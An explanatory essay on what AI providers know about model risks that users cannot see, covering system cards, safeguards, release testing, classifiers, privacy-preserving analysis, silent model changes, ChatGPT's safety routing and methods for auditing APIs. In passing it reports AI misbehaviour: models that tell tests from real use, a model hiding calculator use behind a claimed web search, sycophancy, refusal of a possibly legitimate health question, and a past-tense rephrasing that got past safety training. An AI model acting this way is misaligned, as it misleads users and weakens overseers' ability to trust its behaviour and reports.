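# What AI providers know about model risks and users do not

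## The parties, the product and the kinds of missing information

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. The company behind it learns a good deal about what can go wrong by training a model, testing it, building an app around it and watching how people use it. Users learn very little of this. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not.

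The US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A person who opens the model in a chat window sees a text box and then a reply. Anthropic had results from long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which another Claude model played the user. It published them in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 (a system card is the document a provider publishes with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards). In Anthropic's own app, claude.ai, the model behaved appropriately throughout 96% of these conversations, give or take 6 points. When testers used the API, the programming interface on which other companies build their products, and added no instructions, the figure was 58%, give or take 14 points. Both figures are public, on page 79 of a document of more than 300 pages, but someone chatting in another company's app cannot tell which is closer to what they are getting.

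### Who the parties are

The provider is the company that trains or runs a model and offers it to the public. The user is the person who talks to the model or relies on its output. In the simplest case they deal with each other directly, as when someone subscribes to ChatGPT.

Often a business customer stands between the provider and the user. A retailer, for example, pays for access to a provider's model and builds a customer-service chatbot on it. The retailer knows its customers better than the provider does but knows much less about the model. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes information gaps all along this chain, from the developer of a system to the organisation that uses it and on to the people at the end. An employer that screens job applicants with an AI system, for instance, might need to know whether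 the people in the training data resemble its own applicants.

AI products also affect third parties, who never agreed to anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who appear in sexual images that someone else made with AI and without their consent. They may never have used the product that harmed them. NTIA points out that people affected by an AI system may not even know it is being used, which makes it hard for them to assert their legal rights or seek redress.

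*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) traces one such chain to a 911 emergency call centre in Ohio, which had adopted a service that translates text messages in 55 languages. The service is machine translation rather than a chatbot, but the parties are related in the same way. A software company supplies it and advertises that it runs on Microsoft's Azure platform. Staff at the centre said that Microsoft gives no access to the underlying model or its training data, and the software company had given them no evaluation data either. The researchers asked repeatedly what kind of model was running but never found out for certain.

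Two of their colleagues tried texting the centre in their native languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The system was built for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in texts, and it recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. Nobody tells people who text the centre that a machine is translating, and they see neither the translation nor the language the system detected. It is hard to say whether they are users or third parties, because they rely on the output but did not choose it and do not know it exists.

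### How a company makes and runs a chatbot

Bengio and colleagues describe the production of an AI system in stages, which overlap in practice. Leaving out the gathering and cleaning of data, four steps matter most for a chatbot:

1. Pre-training. The company feeds a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, an immense quantity of text, and often images and audio too. The network's task with text is to predict the next word. When it gets one wrong, the training software adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. Those strengths are the model's "weights". This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it yields a model with broad knowledge that is not yet much of an assistant.
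2. Training on reward signals. A reward signal is a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. It may come from people's judgements of the model's answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum came out right. The company usually also trains the model on worked examples at this point. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including what it refuses to do.
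3. The system prompt. The provider or the business customer writes standing instructions, which the software places ahead of the user's first message. The user does not normally see them in the chat.
4. Filters. Separate programs scan what the user types or what the model produces. They can block a message or pass the request to a different model.

After release the company goes on collecting feedback and updating all of this.

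A safeguard is anything a company adds to a model to prevent harm, such as refusal training, a filter or an age check. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it remains part of the model wherever the model is used. A system prompt or a filter is part of the software around the model, so another company that builds on the model may get neither.

This is why the model differs from the product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The gap between 58% and 96% for Fable 5 reflects the same distinction. Anthropic's reviewers had found the model suggesting substitute behaviours to people who self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute, and attributing diagnoses to users who had never mentioned them. Before release, the company rewrote the claude.ai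 system prompt, and both problems became less frequent there. The rewrite worked less well on replies that endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic says it may have to address in training.

According to the same system card, the claude.ai system prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline. Anthropic notes that without that prompt, the model may still refer them to a helpline that has been out of service for some time. Anthropic encourages companies that build on its model to add comparable safeguards, but an app's users cannot tell whether the company did so.

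### One model, two sets of safeguards

Providers also deliberately make different products from one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) states that Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. "The same" is meant literally, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes two configurations with identical weights.

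The difference affects what a paying user receives. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps send questions that trip the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Opus 4.8, and questions that trip the biology safeguards to Opus 5. Business customers who use the API have to set up this switch themselves. Anthropic also keeps data from Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring.

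A claim about the risks of "the model" is incomplete unless it names the product. The same page has a table of test scores that gives 76.3% for one cybersecurity test, but that is the score of Mythos 5.2, which ordinary subscribers cannot get. A subscriber could mistake it for Fable's score. Someone could also read about the dangers of the unrestricted version and wrongly assume that they apply to the app on their phone.

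### Four cases of missing information

Sometimes another party knows more than the provider, and sometimes no party knows more than the others. This section distinguishes four situations because they call for different remedies.

Most of the debate concerns what the provider knows and the user does not. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays private. They grant that companies can have legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. But they add that secrecy about training data can also conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material. Disclosure can in principle close this gap because the information already exists.

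Users also know things that the provider does not, above all about their own health, age and intentions. Anthropic restricts claude.ai to adults, but the company does not know whether a given user is one. In one request from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, the less restricted twin of Fable 5, someone asks about electrolytes to help keep a friend with bulimia safe. The friend may be real, or the person asking may be the one who is ill. An earlier model had answered requests of this sort. Mythos 5 was more likely to decline them, which Anthropic's reviewers counted as an improvement. But if the friend is real, a refusal leaves a worried person without help.

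Providers' safeguards can flag harmless requests because providers do not know who their users are or what they want the model for. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that its new safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The application process for Mythos is partly a way for customers to supply this missing information. A similar problem arises between companies. NTIA warned that developers who do not know how customers will use a system may make inaccurate claims about it or fail to mention its limits.

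Shared ignorance covers risks that neither the provider nor the user knows about or can measure. Researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet give firm numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Testing before release reduces this ignorance but does not remove it. In one experiment they cite, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense, a weakness that few testers would think to look for.

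Even with the 58% figure, the provider and users both lack some information. The margin of error runs from 44% to 72%. The "user" in those conversations was also a piece of software, so the test does not measure how often the model responds well to real people in distress. More disclosure would not help much here, because the provider does not know that rate either and could disclose only that.

Finally, there are things the provider could find out but has not looked into. At the Ohio call centre, the software company's representative said that the translation tool was meant to shorten response times for people with limited English. Court and colleagues found that no one was measuring whether it did. The centre handles emergencies all day, and comparing response times would not require new technical methods.

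Anthropic's testing on eating disorders is a milder example. The company reports how often Fable 5 gives a safe answer to a single message on the subject. For longer conversations, its experts read transcripts and describe what they find, but Anthropic does not measure how often the answers are safe. It already does this for long conversations about self-harm.

Users cannot tell a risk that the provider has not measured from one that it cannot measure. The difference is whether the provider could have learned about the risk at a reasonable cost, which matters when judging whether it should have known.

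### What a user can judge, and when

Economists also sort goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying and an experience good by using it. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. The standard examples of credence goods are car repairs and medical treatment, where the expert who diagnoses the problem also sells the remedy.

A chatbot has properties of all three kinds. Its price is a search property because customers can look it up. Anthropic, for example, lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens, the pieces of text that providers use to bill business customers. Speed is an experience property, since users can tell within an afternoon whether replies come quickly. The soundness of medical advice is a credence property, because people who ask about a symptom don't know the answer, and a wrong reply can be as fluent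 as a right one. Even recovering afterwards doesn't show that the advice was sound, since they might have recovered anyway.

The boundaries between these categories are not strict. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot wrote, and a patient can take its advice to a doctor, though that takes time and money and defeats some of the purpose of asking a chatbot. Failure rates are harder to check. A user cannot tell from a single conversation whether the product handles such conversations well 58% or 96% of the time. Estimating that rate takes many conversations, and the provider is the one that has them. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for a quality they cannot see, and the economic model of hidden quality starts from this point.

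### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

The missing information discussed so far consists of facts about a product, such as its failure rate or the contents of its training data. A user may also be unable to see what the provider is doing while the service runs. Economists call this hidden action, as opposed to hidden information. Fable 5's first week provided an unusually clear example.

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible to users. A user whose question triggered one got a notice and an answer from a less powerful model. But Fortune (2026) reported that when people asked for help building competing frontier models, Fable 5 still answered, with its effectiveness limited by a safeguard that was, in Anthropic's words, "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break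 its terms of service.

Anthropic described the policy in the system card but created a credence problem, because users could not find out whether the policy was being applied to them. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell a deliberately weakened reply from an ordinary mistake, and neither could someone whose innocent request had set off the safeguard by accident.

AI researchers objected, and Anthropic quickly backed down. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. In a follow-up, Fortune (2026) reported that requests that trigger this safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that business customers using the API would receive a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, two days after publishing it. The restriction stayed in place, but users could now see when it applied to them and take their work elsewhere.

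## What a provider can observe and a user cannot

OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Soon afterwards, in May 2025, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes how it tested and monitored new versions of its models at the time. Most of the checks the document lists leave a record that users never see.

### The records of a release

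The process starts with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions that staff run without real users. They give the developers scores for maths, coding, chat performance and personality.

In-house experts then talk to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These sessions produce mostly impressions. Before the April update, some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The public knows this only because OpenAI wrote about it after the update went wrong.

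Some of OpenAI's safety evaluations can stop a launch. In May 2025, the ones that could mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up), but used them more to track progress than to hold back a release. For big launches, OpenAI describes its safety testing in a system card. The April update came with release notes, which OpenAI later admitted said too little about the changes.

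For its most advanced models and for risky new products, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which employees and outsiders try to make the model misbehave. This shows the company which attacks work. It has a good reason not to publish a full list of them, since anyone could then use those attacks.

OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product. OpenAI can see the totals across these users, who each see only their own chats.

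Providers continue to monitor a model after launch. OpenAI finished rolling out the April update on a Friday, and by Sunday staff had seen enough in early usage and user feedback to start reversing it. A user that weekend could see only their own conversations and what other people posted online.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI promised in the same post that issues such as hallucination and personality could block future launches. That October, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI has also begun to turn incidents into tests. After a model built for long-running tasks misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused that use and wrote new tests based on the failures.

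OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced a method for forecasting how many bad replies a new model will give per 100,000. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

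Providers can run more realistic tests than users can. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less trustworthy. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to make this distinction, the model labelled nearly all the traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The forecasts are useful but uneven. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On banned content, which is all that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The typical forecast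 was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the method was not clearly more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

OpenAI can now estimate before launch how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which no user can do. Williams and colleagues suggest putting these estimates in system cards.

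Some outsiders also see more than they used to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside testers until recently often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Access could also come with strict conditions. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

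In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the evaluators are supposed to see safety material that the company cannot publish and report their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

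OpenAI followed in November with a narrower programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four participating organisations. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to selected internal tests and a handful of models. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

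For ordinary users, the subject of an outside review matters as much as the reviewer's access. METR's October assessment covered how much AI speeds up AI research, and Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither review is designed to measure how often a chatbot gives bad advice about medication.

### Why personal experience cannot reveal a rare risk

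Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful response in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Someone who has had 500 conversations, more than one a day for a year, has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of never having seen a harmful response. They would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A provider can observe far more conversations than any one user. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, uses 100 million conversations a day as a conservative figure for a large chatbot. At that scale, if 1 in 1,000 conversations includes a harmful response, the chatbot gives about 100,000 harmful responses every day.

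The 61% figure assumes that conversations are independent and that each has the same small chance of failure, whoever the user is. In real conversations, that chance varies. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. These were far more common when the topic was relationships rather than software, and when the user seemed more vulnerable. In the chats that risked distorting someone's view of reality, the problem usually got worse as the conversation went on.

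Suppose that all the harmful responses go to 1% of users, who get one in every ten conversations. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but 99% of users never see a harmful response, however long they use the product. A user in the other 1% can expect about 50 in 500 conversations. Most people can truthfully say that the chatbot has always been fine for them, but they can't tell from their own experience whether it is fine for others. The affected users may also struggle to notice the problem if they are vulnerable because of a delusion or a crisis.

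The provider's figure of 100,000 a day is the average rate multiplied by the number of conversations, so it does not assume independence. But it does not show how many people are affected. A provider that counts only conversations could mistake a severe problem affecting a few people for a slight one affecting everybody.

Providers can also miss rare failures when they work with samples. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. With 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests, which look for such failures directly.

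### Why most flags can be wrong

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so providers use classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations into categories. Classifiers make mistakes. When a condition is rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags.

Suppose that 0.1% of users are in a mental health crisis. A classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results look like this:

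| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not in crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. False alarms outnumber real cases because most users are not in crisis. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases, and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in crisis.

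The same errors affect estimates of how common a problem is. The classifier flags 1.09% of users, eleven times the true share. A provider that knows the classifier's error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (1.09% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true share.

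But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. If the provider assumes a rate of 1% when it is really 1.1%, the estimate comes out at about 0.21%, about twice the true value. If the rate is really 0.9%, the estimate falls below zero. For this reason, OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures it reports for rare mental health conversations.

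Comparing a classifier's ratings with people's is only a limited check on its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This suggests that gross errors were rare, but it is weaker evidence that the count of severe cases is accurate, because a rating of "severe" for a chat that a person would call "moderate" counts as agreement. The human ratings are also an uncertain standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

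Classifier errors can also go undetected when OpenAI checks its forecasts. The company uses the same graders before and after release, so a grader that always misses some kind of harm will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

### What chat logs leave out

A log records what someone typed and what the model replied. It does not show whether a person in crisis called a helpline, or whether someone who asked about a dose then took it. If a user never comes back, the log looks the same whether they recovered or came to harm. Some alarming conversations are fiction or jokes, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

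Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm in the conversations. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and later wrote that they regretted it. The researchers could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it, and some people never realise that they acted on bad advice. They therefore regard their count as a likely lower bound. For privacy reasons, they worked with single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone from one month to the next.

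Logs are better evidence of what the model did than of how it affected the user. If the model confirmed a user's belief that the government was following them, the log will contain its reply. Other kinds of research are needed to determine whether the belief grew stronger as a result or would have done so anyway.

### What a provider chooses not to measure

Some gaps in a provider's knowledge come from its own choices. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April 2025 update, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company began adding tests for sycophancy after withdrawing the update and announced tests for emotional reliance in October, which suggests it could have had both earlier.

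The company also chose the metrics in the A/B test. Ratings and usage patterns show whether people like a new version. A company could also ask participants weeks later how they were doing or whether the advice had worked, though that would be slower and some people would not answer.

The forecast also depends on which behaviours and traffic it covers. The simulations of ChatGPT track 20 kinds of bad behaviour and otherwise search only for new forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from the API and business accounts, Temporary Chats, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models and, for technical reasons, chats with file attachments. The forecast therefore misses conversations that people hold in Temporary Chats because the subject is embarrassing or frightening, as well as all use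 of the model through other companies' apps.

### How privacy limits what anyone can learn

Leaving those users out protects their privacy, and many people would not want a company's staff to read their chats in any case. Providers have developed methods for studying conversations in bulk without doing so. Anthropic's is called Clio, and Sharma and colleagues used it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the steps:

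1. A language model extracts the main features of each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. It discards groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 chats.
4. A language model checks the summary of each remaining group for personal information that has slipped through.

Analysts then read summaries of groups. The protection is not absolute, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries.

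Discarding small groups of conversations protects individuals but hides rare problems. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about 15 times. If those 15 conversations formed their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would exclude them. A classifier built for that failure could still count them, but someone would first have to know to look for it.

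Google uses a method with a stronger guarantee, called differential privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for AI-made images, which the analysts could not view individually. In its simplest form, differential privacy means that adding or removing any one conversation can change the probability of any given result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε sets how strict the protection is. Analysts achieve this by adding random noise, so patterns that appear in only a few conversations tend to get lost. Microsoft uses a simpler approach. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of chats with its Copilot assistant, reports only figures that combine more than 200 users.

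Monitoring users for safety conflicts with protecting their privacy. A provider that linked each person's chats over several months would be more likely to notice gradual harm, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, but it would also have to build a file on every user, including the great majority who were fine.

Outside researchers usually have to find people who will share their chats. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers reached through a data company. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people with the most painful or embarrassing conversations are probably less willing to share them. Providers cannot solve this problem just by removing names and releasing the logs. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) shows that AI systems can infer things about people from donated histories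 even without identifying details.

Williams and colleagues tested how well an outsider could make the same forecasts with public data. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to have published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers could calculate these errors only because they could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's real traffic, which an outside auditor would not have.

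## Model changes that users cannot detect

Users' knowledge of a chatbot can go out of date because companies often change a product without changing its name. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, and promised more reliable facts and more focused answers in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The news site The Decoder reported that the update applied only to ordinary chats, not to ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The same name therefore covered two versions that behaved differently.

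### How a product changes under the same name

Further training changes a model most thoroughly because it alters the weights. In August 2024 OpenAI changed GPT-4o by adding and removing training data and trying new methods. The company admitted in its *Model Release Notes* that it did not yet know how to describe in detail how the responses differed. Users can notice a new tone, longer answers or more emoji, but they are much less likely to notice a change in the accuracy of medical answers.

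A company can also edit the system prompt. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told the model in Claude Code, its coding tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Users could hardly have noticed that the code was slightly worse, though they could see that the replies were shorter.

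Some models work through a problem before they answer, and the company decides how long they may take. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened this time on two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also mistakenly shortened the time on the Extended setting, which is meant for questions where depth and accuracy matter more. Users could notice only that answers came faster, which many would welcome.

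Users can easily notice a new filter if it blocks a request that used to work, but not if it only weakens the answer, as Fable 5's safeguard against building competing models did at first.

Routing means sending some messages to a different model. For example, ChatGPT switches paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Users may see a label or notice that the speed or style changes partway through a conversation.

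A company can save computing power by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. The quantized model may make more mistakes, but most of its replies will look normal. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) states that the company never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, but its customers have no direct way to check this.

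Some developers buy access to models through resellers, who can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a dishonest reseller does best by using the cheaper model for only a small share of replies. This saves money, and most replies still come from the model the customer paid for.

### Changes that the provider missed

Anthropic wrote its postmortem because three bugs had made Claude worse in August and early September 2025. One of them sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because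 the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. These errors were obvious, but most of the damage was harder to see. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic at first could not tell their complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. For several weeks, some users had better evidence of the problem than the company did, though they could not have known the cause.

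### ChatGPT's safety routing in autumn 2025

Many ChatGPT users already distrusted routing before OpenAI applied it to sensitive conversations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, included a router that chose among several models for each request. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model, though some of the models it used were weaker and cheaper than others. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some people felt that all their questions were going to the cheaper ones.

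On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would "soon" also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

Between September 25 and 28, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models, according to the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued by a movement that wanted to keep GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on social media that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. He said that the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

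That description was broader than "acute distress". To find out how much broader, a user who writes under the name Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, along with technical data that named the model behind each reply (Lex, 2025, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*). GPT-5 answered when Lex asked ChatGPT to "Distil that last reply for me", but a model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety answered when Lex used a pet name for the chatbot and wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

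Lex's data are good evidence that the router sometimes rerouted harmless messages. They don't show how often this happened to other people, because all 48 exchanges came from one user with a strong view of the matter. The two requests also differ in more than one way, so either the praise or the pet name could have triggered the switch.

How visible the routing was depended partly on the device. A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a label that named GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o. In another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a user reports that the mobile app gave no sign of the routing and that the desktop version showed the model only when users hovered over a small icon. Nield writes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that nobody could turn the routing off.

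OpenAI had announced the plan, and some users could see when the system switched models. But OpenAI had not told people when the test began, and its example had not conveyed the range of messages that would trigger a switch. People who checked only the model menu would have been wrong about which model was answering.

On October 3, ChatGPT began sending conversations with people in distress to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had chosen the automatic setting or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better in these conversations and said that it now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, documented the new training.

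The complaints continued in November, when OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported that users had been rerouted after venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Many wanted paying customers to be able to opt out. The Decoder cautioned that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while most ChatGPT users never explore the choice of models.

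### The allegation about costs

The #keep4o campaign claims on its website that OpenAI called the routing a safety measure but that it "effectively reduces inference cost" (the cost of running the models). In its press release, the campaign accuses OpenAI of deliberately degrading older models to push customers towards more profitable ones, and asks US regulators to investigate. It also alleges that OpenAI silently rerouted all GPT-4.1 conversations on November 10 while its status page still showed "Fully Operational".

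The campaign gives no cost figures to support the claim. Companies use routing to save money, and Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) attributes the general boom in routing to worries about AI costs. But OpenAI's published September plan was to send sensitive messages to models that spend longer on each answer, which normally takes more computing power. The October switch to GPT-5 Instant probably made the routing cheaper than in September. Whether it was cheaper than letting GPT-4o answer depends on what each model costs to run, which OpenAI knows but users do not.

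In a 2026 forum thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a paying customer reports that technical data listed a much smaller model than the one they had selected. A reply written on behalf of "our team" says that access to some models may be temporarily limited "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. Such limits would explain some substitutions, but they don't show that substitutions were common.

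### How outsiders test for changes

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a change. Outsiders have to compare many replies and decide which differences are relevant.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its code that ran without editing had dropped from 52% to 10%.

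The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score and one that always answered "not prime" would have got zero, even if neither could identify primes. The newer GPT-4 had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the study's code test counted as failure even if the code was fine. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The study is still cited as evidence of change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), for instance, cites it as a reason to monitor models continuously. The study is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable overall.

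More recent methods ask only whether two sets of replies come from the same source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines one of these, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin had developed the year before. It works like this:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as requests to continue a paragraph, and sends each one several times to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the advertised model.
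2. A program scores how similar any two replies to the same prompt are. A simple score is the share of positions at which both have the same character.
3. The program adds the average similarity among the trusted replies to the average among the suspect replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. This gives the squared "maximum mean discrepancy", or MMD. If both sets come from the same model, it should be close to zero.
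4. To see whether the result could be chance, the program mixes all the replies together, splits them at random into two new sets and repeats the calculation many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a discrepancy as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Suppose two trusted replies agree at 60% of positions on average, two suspect replies also agree at 60%, and a trusted and a suspect reply agree at 45%. The squared discrepancy is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

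The 5% threshold means the test wrongly flags about one honest seller in twenty. Gao and colleagues reported that, with about ten replies per prompt, it typically detected real changes 77% of the time. When they tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of the original weights.

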